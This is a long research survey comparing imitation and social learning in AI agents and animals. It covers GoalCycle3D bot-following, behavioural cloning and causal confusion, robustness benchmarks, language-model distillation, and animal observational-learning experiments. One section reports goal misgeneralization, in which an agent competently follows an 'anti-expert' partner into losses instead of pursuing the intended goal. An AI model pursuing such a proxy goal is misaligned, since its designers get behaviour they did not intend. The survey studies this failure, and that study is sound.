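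Several tests of this kind used DeepMind's GoalCycle3D agent, which could follow the scripted bot and remember its circuit but could not solve the task alone.

### Two correct directions

In GoalCycle3D, a circuit earns the same reward in either direction. The bot demonstrates only one direction, chosen at random for each task, so the bot's example is the agent's only reason to prefer that direction.

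Bhoopchand and colleagues used this feature for a two-option test, a method from research on animal learning. They ran pairs of episodes in which the bot went round in opposite directions, and counted how many of the agent's correct laps went the same way as the bot's. The worlds were flat and empty, so neither direction was harder. Over 1,000 trials, every lap the agent completed matched the bot's direction.

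An agent that found the circuit by itself and picked a direction at random would match the expert about half the time. Laps within a trial aren't independent, because an agent that sets off one way will probably keep going that way, so it is safer to count trials than laps. If the trials were independent, 1,000 trials without a mismatch would put the true mismatch rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

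*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* raises the possibility that an agent might solve the task independently, but only when another agent is present. Such an agent would do well beside the bot and badly alone, as would an agent that used the bot's information. This test can distinguish the two because an agent solving the task independently would choose a direction unrelated to the bot's. The 1,000 trials rule out such an unrelated choice.

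An agent that could work out the order itself, but tended to stay close to others, would also go the same way as the bot every time, so a perfect match does not prove that an agent needs the bot to find the circuit. The solo test rules this out here, because the agent failed without the bot. The match also does not measure how often the agent succeeded, since the researchers counted only correct, complete laps.

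This test would not work in Ndousse's Goal Cycle, where only one direction earns reward. A follower and an agent that had discovered the order would both go in that direction.

### Wrong demonstrations

In the two-option test, copying the bot always benefited the agent. The researchers also had the bot demonstrate incorrect routes, so that copying it made the agent lose points. The agent could have detected the errors from its own rewards.

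The 2022 preprint shows one episode for each of four conditions:

| Bot's behaviour | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Absent throughout | Did not solve the task |
| Correct route for half the episode, then absent | Followed the bot, then repeated the correct route |
| Correct route for half the episode, then an incorrect one | Followed the bot on both routes |
| Incorrect route for half the episode, then absent | Followed the bot, then repeated the incorrect route |

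The condition in which the bot switches to an incorrect route may be the most informative, but the 2023 journal article leaves it out. The agent had followed the correct route for 900 steps when the bot changed course. When the bot disappeared at the same point in another episode, the agent could continue on the correct route alone. But when the bot stayed and took the incorrect route, the agent followed it. While the bot is visible, its current position seems to outweigh both the agent's memory and the penalties.

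The agent also repeated an incorrect route after the bot had gone. If it had accepted penalties only to stay near the bot, it would have had no reason to continue. The agent had apparently remembered what the bot did without taking account of whether the route earned a reward.

One episode per condition shows that these things can happen, not how often they do.

Random errors did much less harm than a wrong route. The researchers added noise to the bot's movements, though the agent had never encountered such noise in training. The agent could still recall the best route with up to 30% noise and follow the bot successfully with up to 50%. Above that, the bot performed too poorly to be useful. A moderately noisy bot presumably still reached the right spheres most of the time, so copying it still helped.

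### Swapping the partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues tested the same agent on a larger scale in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), after one of the agent's developers alerted them to the problem. They paired it with an expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always headed for an incorrect sphere. The partner stayed for the whole episode. The researchers ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres across with obstacles and five spheres.

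An anti-expert can keep making errors indefinitely. Each sphere neighbours only two of the other four on the correct circuit. After an error, the game treats the sphere just entered as a new starting point, so the anti-expert can make another error by moving to a sphere that doesn't neighbour this one. An agent that follows the anti-expert loses a point for each error.

| Partner | Agent's behaviour | Agent's score |
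|---|---|---|
| Expert | Followed it | About as high as the expert's |
| Random bot | Followed it | About the same as moving at random |
| None | Nobody to follow | About the same as with the random bot |
| Anti-expert | Followed it | Far below moving at random |

Moving at random or doing nothing usually earns 0 or 1 point in this game, which is more than the agent earned with the anti-expert.

The agent did not score higher with a random bot present. This doesn't rule out that the agent could find the order itself, because it was busy following the bot.

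The researchers say the agent performed poorly without a partner because it had learned to expect one at the start. A bot was present for at least part of every training episode. This may be right, but an agent that had never learned to find the order would fail in the same way.

The social learners that Ndousse and colleagues trained seem more discriminating than the DeepMind agent, because randomly moving agents in Maze did not mislead them. But they also had an expert available, while the DeepMind agent had only one partner at a time. Its behaviour with the random bot therefore doesn't show which partner it would have followed if it had a choice.

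### The wrong goal or a missing ability

Shah and colleagues classify the agent's behaviour as *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Di Langosco et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Shah and colleagues produced a capability failure in the same agent by turning its observations upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map.

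The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned points only for entering spheres in the correct order and never for following the bot. But the bot was always right in training, so following it earned the same points as pursuing the correct order. Testing the agent with the anti-expert separates the two goals, because following a bot that takes the wrong order does not earn those points.

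It is not obvious how to describe the goal the agent ended up with. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a post on DeepMind's website, describes it as following the red agent, its partner. That fits the partner swaps, but not the episode in which the agent kept repeating an incorrect route after its partner had gone. The research paper's description, "imitate demonstration", fits both. Both descriptions summarise behaviour and don't require the network to represent a goal explicitly.

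Shah and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralization. The agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, its behaviour must not fit the intended goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. They count an agent as capable if it could learn to do the task well with little extra training compared to learning it from scratch.

It is debatable whether the DeepMind agent meets the first condition. Shah and colleagues credit it with two capabilities, moving around the environment and imitating another agent. To visit the spheres in the correct order when paired with an anti-expert, it would also have to discover that order. A similarly trained agent learned to discover the order in an easier game with four spheres, but this doesn't show that the agent in the partner-swap experiments could learn to do so quickly.

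A good reply is that the agent could have avoided most of its losses without discovery, by standing still so that it entered no more spheres. It didn't, which suggests that following the bot had become more than a means of earning reward. The case therefore fits the general idea of goal misgeneralization well, though it is less certain that it meets the strict definition.

A low solo score doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent that cannot find the order will score about 0 alone, but so will one that could find it but has learned only to imitate, because it has nobody to imitate.

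A large loss beside an anti-expert is more informative, because an agent can keep losing points only by getting past the obstacles and entering one sphere after another. It must therefore still be able to navigate and follow. The score can't show whether the agent is capable of discovery. By Shah and colleagues' definition, it would count as capable if it learned to find the order alone much faster than an untrained network. Its low solo score would then be a better candidate for goal misgeneralization.

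Both failures can occur together, as they did when Borsa and colleagues left a novice in nine rooms without an expert. The novice waited for the expert, which fits the goal of following, but it also didn't know the layout, which it needed to know to act alone.

### A route or an order

The wrong demonstrations show that the agent can remember what the bot did, but not whether it remembers a path over the ground or the order of the coloured spheres. The spheres never moved during a training episode, so the agent could earn the same reward by remembering either one.

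An agent that remembers the order has learned the hidden fact that makes the game difficult and could use it even if the spheres moved, whereas a remembered path is useful only while the layout stays the same.

The recall tests provide some evidence of what the agent remembers, but none of it is decisive. The agent could recall a good route from a noisy bot, so it was probably not replaying the bot's exact movements, though it might have remembered a smoother version of the path. In games with six spheres, recall was weaker when the route crossed itself many times. This is slight evidence that the agent remembered a path rather than the order of the colours, because a list of six colours is the same length however tangled the route. But routes with more crossings also tend to be longer, so the agent has to remember either one for more steps. With five spheres, crossings made no difference.

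The researchers also found a "goal neuron" in the agent's memory that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it had earned a reward. This signal could help the agent remember an order of spheres, but it could also help it track its progress along a path. The finding does not show that the neuron distinguishes one sphere from another.

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose moving the spheres when the expert disappears. If the agent still scored well, that would be strong evidence that it remembered the order. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have remembered only a path, or it might have remembered the order but been disrupted by a change it had never seen in training.

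The experimenter could reduce this ambiguity by swapping the spheres' positions instead of moving them to empty ground. Suppose the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and after the swap the old route passes the spheres in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Each step on the old route then leads to a sphere that is not next to the previous one in the correct circuit.

| What the agent does after the swap | Points per lap |
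|---|---:|
| Follows the remembered order | +5 |
| Walks the remembered path | −5 |
| Stops or moves aimlessly | About 0 |

The table leaves out the first lap, when the agent is still adjusting. As with the anti-expert, a large loss would be informative because an agent could hardly lose that much without following a specific plan.

### Training with unreliable experts

Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the agent's copying of errors to its training, in which it met only near-perfect experts. A simple calculation shows why such training gives an agent no reason to check the expert. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the bots in a five-sphere game are experts and the rest are anti-experts. An agent that always copies its partner gains 5 points per lap from an expert and loses 5 from an anti-expert, so its average is

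$$5q - 5(1-q) = 5(2q-1)$$

An agent that copies its partner until the first penalty, and then stops entering spheres, gains about $5q$. Checking is therefore worth about

$$5q - 5(2q-1) = 5(1-q)$$

points per lap. If every bot is an expert, $q = 1$ and checking is worth nothing. If one bot in ten is an anti-expert, it is worth half a point per lap.

As a remedy, the researchers propose training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones that pursue different objectives. They expect this to teach agents *selective social learning*, which means deciding what to learn from which expert and when to explore independently. They report no test of this hypothesis.

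Shah and colleagues tested greater variety as a remedy in CoinRun, a video game where an agent must reach a coin while avoiding enemies. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end. It typically ignored a coin placed elsewhere and scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting coins only by accident. When they varied the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it anywhere.

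A little variety was enough in CoinRun, but GoalCycle3D may be harder. A CoinRun agent that stops heading for the end of the level can go to the coin, whereas a GoalCycle3D agent that stops following an anti-expert has to discover the correct order itself, which the DeepMind agent had never learned to do. Training with anti-experts might therefore produce an agent that recognises a bad demonstration and then does nothing. Doing nothing would be an improvement in this game, but the solo score would stay as low as before.

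The proportion of bad experts would probably matter too. If half the partners are anti-experts, copying every partner earns nothing on average by the calculation above, so an agent might never start copying. Cook and colleagues' results with more and less reliable oracles also favour training with experts of intermediate reliability. But those experiments measured progress over several generations, not whether an agent could recognise and reject a bad demonstrator.

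Shah and colleagues point out that, more generally, designers must anticipate which kinds of variety will matter. An agent trained with both experts and anti-experts might learn to judge a partner by its first few spheres and trust it from then on. It would still be misled by a bot that began correctly and went wrong halfway through. A fair test of selective learning would therefore include a kind of unreliable expert the agent had not met in training.

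## Agents trained on recorded demonstrations

An agent trained on recordings always acts without a live expert, so researchers can't test it by removing one. In the environment where the expert made the recordings, the agent can score well just by repeating the recorded motions. Researchers have to change the environment to find out whether the agent learned more than that.

### The behavioural cloning loss

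Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, each made up of a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert took there. In the form that Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) use in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bc}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

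A state-action pair adds about 0.1 to the average loss if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The loss doesn't include reward, and it covers only states that the expert visited.

Researchers usually test a clone by computing the same loss on recordings they left out of training. A low *validation loss* shows that the clone can predict the expert's next action while the expert is in control. Like reward earned beside a live expert, it doesn't show what the agent will do by itself.

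### Compounding error

A clone that rarely makes mistakes can still do badly, because one mistake may take it to a state that the recordings don't cover. Suppose an expert earns 1 point at every step of a 100-step task, and its clone makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step. If the clone recovers immediately, it loses 0.1 points per episode on average. If it never recovers and earns nothing more, its average loss is

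$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1 - 0.999^{t}\big) \approx 4.9$$

In a 200-step task the loss is 18.8 points, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if an expert always takes the same action in the same state, a clone with error probability $\epsilon$ loses at most about $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$ over $H$ steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates this general limit, which is 10 points for the first task above and 40 for the second. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that behavioural cloning has no better general guarantee of this kind.

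Errors can grow faster or slower in particular settings. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) discusses a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors can grow exponentially when a clone learns continuous actions, such as steering angles, by reducing the average distance between its actions and the expert's. Under certain stability conditions, a suitable choice of policies keeps the growth linear.

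A common remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, in which the clone acts and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the clone reaches. DAgger often works better than plain cloning, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that the improvement may come from something other than reduced compounding, such as a different loss function.

A clone's low score is ambiguous even in the familiar environment. The clone may have learned the wrong rule, or it may agree with the expert almost everywhere and fail because of one rare mistake.

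### The brake light

A clone can also predict the expert's actions from a cue that accompanies them instead of from their cause, an error called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

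The validation loss doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose, for example, that the expert brakes ten times in 1,000 steps, for 20 steps each time. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each braking and the first step after it ends, so it matches the expert in 98% of steps. But when the network drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

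The researchers tested this on two standard control problems and three Atari games. One group of clones saw the previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a number in the corner of the screen. The other group saw random noise in place of that input in the control problems, and the unaltered screen in the games. Both groups used the same network design and demonstrations, and both had almost no error on held-out recordings.

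With more demonstrations, the clones without the extra input approached the expert's reward. The clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they had lower validation loss than the clones without it but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A clone that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not. But when driving in the game, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although collision counts varied widely. The comparison does not include a score for the expert driver.

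Like a follower, a clone that repeats the previous action relies on the expert. Repeating was usually right in the recordings because the expert had chosen the previous action. When the clone acts alone, the previous action is its own, so it no longer has the expert's guidance.

Practising in the environment can reveal that such a cue is false. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) lets the imitator act during training, while a second network learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. The imitator earns reward for being hard to distinguish. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, GAIL agents learned about equally well with and without the extra input. However, they needed about 1,500 episodes of practice, and GAIL did no better than chance on the Atari games.

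*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues had manually added the misleading cue to simplified environments. It argues that repeating the previous action is also a widespread problem when agents trained by behavioral cloning are given ordinary observation histories. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as common and uses records of where people look to reduce it.

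Other false cues go unnoticed until the environment changes. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may be using the bowl to locate the cup, which works until someone moves the bowl.

### Changing one thing at a time

Toyer and colleagues built MAGICAL to make such changes systematically. A simulated robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace containing coloured blocks and goal regions. MAGICAL has eight tasks, such as pushing a block into a corner or arranging blocks in a line. Each imitator learned from ten human demonstrations that all began with the same arrangement.

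The researchers then changed one aspect of the task at a time. They trained each method five times per task and ran each trained policy 100 times on each version. Scores range from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstrator, and the table shows their averages across tasks.

| Version of the task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---:|---:|
| As demonstrated | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Everything moved slightly, by up to 5% of the possible range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
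| New block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The layout test leaves out one easy task. Without that task, behavioural cloning would score 0.59 on the demonstrated version, so the drop is still large. In a task where the robot had to push a mismatched block out of its region, the agents drove in a similar forward arc wherever they started, so they had apparently learned the movement but not its purpose.

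The most instructive comparison is between two GAIL agents that had to drive into a coloured region. One saw the workspace from the robot's position and the other from a fixed viewpoint.

| View | As demonstrated | New layout | New colour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From the robot | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fixed | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Both types of agent performed perfectly in the demonstrated setting but had learned different behaviours. Agents with the robot's view tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works in most layouts. In new layouts, agents with the fixed view often spun in place or got stuck in a corner. With a new colour, however, the fixed-view agents did better. A researcher who tested only one of these changes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which type of agent generalised better.

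The researchers did not report how well their demonstrators performed on the altered versions, so the expert's score on them is an assumption. A score of 1 means perfect performance by definition, and the researchers chose tasks that they expected a person to be able to work out from the demonstrations. The assumption is plausible, since a person who can push a red block into a corner can surely push a blue one. If it is right, the expert would have succeeded where the imitators failed, whereas Ndousse's three-goal experts failed on four goals themselves.

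Current robot policies do much better but have similar weaknesses. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that *See What Matters* (2026) describes as saturated. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced altered versions of these tasks, with seven kinds of change.

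*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 96.8% of standard LIBERO trials and 80.0% of 10,030 altered ones, without further training. Success also depends on the kind of change. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded 98.3% of the time under new lighting, but only 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose for the robot.

Performance also depends on the size of the change. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of the GR00T-N1.7 policy fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved further. A single figure for performance in "new environments" therefore depends on which changes the researchers include. LIBERO-Plus grades a task's difficulty by how many of four existing models complete it, so its grades don't show how hard a human demonstrator would find the task.

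### Imitating ChatGPT

Language models can also learn from recorded experts, as when a weaker model learns to produce text similar to a stronger model's recorded answers. In 2023, several groups claimed that small open models trained this way were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations and answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

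The results were different on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad imitation data also did not improve performance on the researchers' tests of coding and general knowledge.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitator with the most training data did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered a second time, it used a list again in 83% of cases. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

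The researchers also trained models on only 6,000 examples that resembled Natural Questions. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. Imitation could therefore improve performance on a task that the data covered, even though training on a much larger and broader collection had worsened performance on that task.

Natural Questions is a hard test of imitation because it depends on stored facts. A model can't infer who won a championship from the way ChatGPT answers other questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about skills such as reasoning, where a method learned on one problem might help with another. The researchers also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen some test questions in training, and that they tried only simple ways of collecting data.

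### Distilled models since 2025

Training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model is called *distillation*, and is now a standard way to build smaller models. Many teacher models now produce long chains of reasoning, which give the student more to learn from than the answer alone.

Some results contradict the "false promise" if it is read as a general claim. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), a student model scored 84.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and 72.2% on the 2025 AIME. A model that had copied only the style of mathematical reasoning could hardly have scored so well. But competition problems resemble one another, so new ones may still be a familiar kind of task.

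*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with six student models trained on its outputs, using six kinds of problem. It also tested, for each student, a counterpart of the same model family and size that had not been trained on R1's outputs. The largest student averaged 96.4%, close to R1's 97.2%, but its counterpart scored 95.3%, so most of the student's ability may not have come from R1.

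A fairer measure is the share of the original gap that distillation closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{baseline}}{\text{teacher} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the student before training or, for Hu and colleagues, the average of the counterparts. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) tested the teacher, the untrained student and the trained student on unfamiliar material. The students trained on 300 chart questions from ChartQA, then answered questions from two other chart collections, CharXiv and ChartQAPro.

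| Test | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Share closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions, broad data (Gudibande and colleagues) | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| Natural Questions, targeted data (Gudibande and colleagues) | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| CharXiv (*Do As I Do, Not As I Say*) | 25.8 | 27.8 | 41.2 | 13% |
| ChartQAPro (*Do As I Do, Not As I Say*) | 27.6 | 32.4 | 40.6 | 37% |
| Syllogisms (Hu and colleagues) | 83.9 | 96.4 | 100 | 78% |
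| Relational reasoning (Hu and colleagues) | 78.7 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 55% |
| Intuitive reasoning (Hu and colleagues) | 64.8 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 10% |

The later students gained some reasoning ability. They gained least on intuitive reasoning, which required common-sense judgements about causes, and on one of the unfamiliar chart collections. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' narrower finding that imitation helps most on tasks the training data covers well. However, the rows are not strictly comparable, because the models and amounts of training differ. Hu and colleagues also did not group their tasks by similarity to the training data.

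The chart students in the table learned by ordinary supervised training. The researchers also tried *on-policy distillation*, in which the teacher guides the student on text the student has produced. Like DAgger, this addresses compounding error, which arises because a student trained only on the teacher's text must later continue its own. After training on 300 questions, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point on both unfamiliar collections, so the difficulty there was probably something other than compounding error.

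In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student attempted 44 tasks unlike those in its training. The teacher completed 20 of them. The student tried each task twice and completed 9 in one round and 11 in the other, about half the teacher's score. It completed 14 tasks at least once, but the teacher had only one try at each, so comparing 14 with 20 overstates how close the student came.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports results that seem to point the other way. It studied distillation during pretraining, when a language model first learns from large amounts of text. Compared with a student trained without a teacher, a student trained with one small teacher was 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better at predicting other text. Because the comparison was with another student rather than with the teacher, the result shows that distillation can help with unfamiliar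 text, but not that the student kept the teacher's ability.

The later studies also make the contrast between style and content less clear. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student model used words much as its teacher did, including those that link the steps of an argument, and suggests that this style makes the reasoning more effective. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), student models improved even when all their training examples ended in wrong answers, partly because many of the steps were still sound.

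But a student can copy the amount of reasoning without learning when it is needed. Hu and colleagues compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the counterparts and 0.34 for the students. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but divided it differently among the problems. They were generally more accurate than the counterparts, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that they reasoned worse, but it does suggest that they reached their answers differently from the teacher.

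As with de Haan's clones, a lower loss does not guarantee a better student. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that students trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had a lower training loss than those trained on reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss, but did worse on later tests. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, however, the best student also had the lowest training loss.

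### Recorded and live experts

In both kinds of training, an agent can do well on the usual measure by relying on something that disappears when conditions change. An agent trained alongside a live expert can rely on the expert, and one trained on recordings can rely on a brake light, a familiar layout or a type of question.

Unlike in plain cloning, a novice that learns beside a live expert acts during training and receives reward for the result, so a driver that never braked would soon be penalised. But reward does not correct the novice's reliance on a competent expert in the same way.

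Failure is easier to interpret in one respect when an agent was trained on recorded demonstrations. The agent never had a live expert to wait for, so its low score can't come from a habit of waiting or from being without an expert for the first time. For the same reason, these experiments can't measure how much an agent depends on an expert's presence, or whether it can use a new expert when one is available.

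The recordings also tend to show people or models that already know what to do. MAGICAL's demonstrators knew the goal of each task, so an imitator could at best learn to carry out a known task in new conditions. Recordings of Goal Cycle experts do include the search for the right order. Ndousse's clones scored low in new environments, but new experts were present there, so the scores don't show how well the clones could search alone.

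## Experiments with animals and people

Psychologists who study animal learning faced the same problem long before anyone trained artificial agents alongside experts. An animal that follows an experienced companion to food may eat as well as its companion without having learned to find food. In 1988, the psychologist Bennett Galef proposed a criterion for whether the follower has learned something of its own: stimuli that do not depend on the leader must come to control its behaviour. A rat that turns left at a mark on the wall meets this criterion, even if it first came across the mark while following, but a rat that turns left because the leader did so does not.

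### Following a leader

Several experimenters trained rats to follow another rat to food in a T-shaped maze, where only the leader's turn showed which arm to choose. Zentall (2006) argues in *Imitation* that the leader works like any other signal, and that the experimenter could replace it with an arrow or a block of wood pulled on a string. Even if rats learned faster from a live leader, they might find another rat easier to notice than a block of wood. The followers had learned to use a cue and had no way to tell which arm to choose without it.

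Passing a solo test does not show how an animal learned. In *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals* (2012), Zentall considers a fish separated from food by a transparent partition with a small hole. The fish follows a companion through the hole and later swims through alone. It meets Galef's criterion, but it may have found the hole only because fish tend to stay together. To find out whether watching is enough, an experimenter would have to stop the fish from following its companion during the demonstration.

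The psychologist Albert Bandura made a related distinction in 1969 between copying a model at about the time of the demonstration and copying it later. An animal that copies later must have stored something about what it saw, because the model is no longer there. Zentall suggests calling copying immediate after a delay of seconds and deferred after minutes or more. Deferred copying corresponds to recall in artificial agents.

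### Eating food that others find

Animals that feed in groups can eat food that others have found, which biologists call *scrounging*. In 1987, Giraldeau and Lefebvre reported that pigeons that had scrounged failed to learn the food-finding behaviour themselves. Like Ndousse's novices, these pigeons could collect the reward while another did the work.

In *The social transmission of spatial information in homing pigeons*, Burt de Perera and Guilford (1999) trained five demonstrator pigeons to find food in an indoor arena with nine lidded cups on a 12-by-12 grid. Other pigeons then visited the arena, either with a demonstrator or alone, and all of them returned alone for a second visit. To compare the two groups, the researchers recorded how long each bird took, how many grid squares it crossed and how many wrong lids it flipped.

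The pigeons that had first visited with a demonstrator walked further on the second visit and flipped more wrong lids. Visiting with a knowledgeable companion had left them worse at finding the food than visiting alone the same number of times. But the comparison doesn't show that scrounging was the cause. The companion may have distracted them, or they may have searched less while it was there. The second visit was also their first time alone in the arena, whereas the other pigeons had been alone there before. An artificial novice that has always trained beside an expert is likewise alone for the first time when the expert is removed, which may itself make the task harder.

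A study of marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, points the other way. In *Scrounging facilitates social learning in common marmosets*, Caldwell and Whiten tested whether 59 marmosets could learn to slide a small door sideways to reach food. The animals had one of five kinds of experience before the test:

| Experience before the test | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| Shared the apparatus with a trained demonstrator, and could scrounge | The effect of close contact with an expert |
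| Watched a trained demonstrator through wire mesh | The effect of watching alone |
| Shared the apparatus with an untrained marmoset | The effect of having company |
| Used the apparatus alone | The effect of practice |
| None | How many marmosets solve the task anyway |

Caldwell and Whiten concluded that scrounging helped the marmosets learn. The marmosets that shared the apparatus with an untrained partner are a useful control because they also had company and access to the door. If the marmosets with a trained partner do better, company and practice cannot fully explain the difference.

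However, the marmosets that could scrounge also had a close view of the demonstrator and could touch the door, so the design does not isolate the effect of eating the demonstrator's food. To isolate it, the experimenter would need another group that worked next to the demonstrator but could not take its food.

The pigeons and marmosets may have differed because their scroungers had to attend to different things. A marmoset that eats at an open door is next to the mechanism it needs to learn about. A pigeon that can get food by running to whichever bird has found some has more reason to watch the other birds than to learn where or how they find it. Marmosets also live in tolerant family groups that feed close together, so a young or unskilled animal can stay near an expert without being driven off. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

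### The two-action method

An animal that succeeds alone after watching a demonstrator may not have copied what the demonstrator did. In a 1968 experiment by John and colleagues, cats that watched another cat press a lever for food took less time to learn to press it than cats that watched another cat being fed without pressing. But the moving lever may have drawn the observers' attention, so they went to it sooner and worked out the rest by trial and error. Psychologists call this effect *local enhancement* when a demonstrator draws attention to a place and *stimulus enhancement* when it draws attention to a kind of object.

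One control is to have a demonstrator draw attention to the object without showing the solution. In *Testing for social learning and imitation in common marmosets*, Caldwell and Whiten used an "artificial fruit", a container that an animal must open to get the food inside. Four marmosets watched another marmoset open the container and eat, and four others watched one eat food from the outside without opening it. With so few animals per group, the comparison could detect only large differences.

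The *two-action method* controls for attention without a demonstrator that does less. The experimenter picks a task with two or more solutions, shows different solutions to different observers, and records which solution each observer uses. All the observers see a successful demonstrator handling the same object in the same place. Attention to the object could explain why they all learn quickly, but not why they prefer the solution they saw.

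Dawson and Foss introduced the method in 1965 with budgerigars that had to take a lid off a dish of food. Their demonstrators had each learned a different technique by trial and error. One pushed the lid off with its beak, another twisted it off with its beak, and another gripped it with its foot and pulled. Each observer later used its own demonstrator's technique. Galef and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1986 and found a similar but smaller effect. Bhoopchand and colleagues used the same logic to test whether their agent went round the goals in the bot's direction.

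Zentall objects that in the budgerigar experiment, the lids moved differently too, not just the demonstrators. An observer could have learned that a lid slides off when pushed, and then pushed it, without copying the demonstrator's movement. This is called *affordance learning*, and it does not require a demonstrator. Klein and Zentall showed pigeons a screen that moved away from a feeder by itself, to the left for some birds and to the right for others. The pigeons later tended to push the screen in the direction they had seen it move.

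To test whether animals copy an action or only learn its effect on an object, researchers can use two actions that have the same effect. Akins and Zentall did this in 1996 with Japanese quail, whose demonstrators pressed a treadle for food with either the beak or the foot. The treadle moved the same way in both cases, so observers could not learn from its movement which body part to use. They still tended to use the same one as their demonstrator.

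| Alternative to copying | Control |
|---|---|
| Another animal's presence makes the observer more active or less afraid | Provide a companion that doesn't know the task |
| The demonstrator draws attention to a place or object | Show different observers different actions on the same object |
| The observer learns how the object moves | Let the object move by itself, or use two actions that move it identically |

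Heyes and Dawson (1990) let rats watch a demonstrator push an overhead bar 50 times, always to the left or always to the right. The observers then earned food for pushing it either way, but tended to push it in the demonstrator's direction. In a later experiment, Heyes and colleagues moved the bar to an adjacent wall before the test, so that pushing it in the same direction relative to the rat's body sent it towards a different part of the cage. The observers still matched the demonstrator's direction relative to the body, so they weren't just sending the bar to a familiar place.

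Mitchell and colleagues (1999) then turned the bar 180 degrees between the demonstration and the test, and the observers tended to push in the opposite direction to the demonstrator. The researchers suggested that the demonstrator had left its scent on one side of the bar. An observer attracted to that side would push the bar in the demonstrator's direction if the bar had not been turned, and in the opposite direction if it had. Scent does not explain all the results, because observers matched a demonstrator only if they had seen it receive food for pushing, and an unrewarded demonstrator would presumably leave scent too. The effect was also hard to reproduce. By one 1997 estimate, an experimenter would need more than 33 observers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

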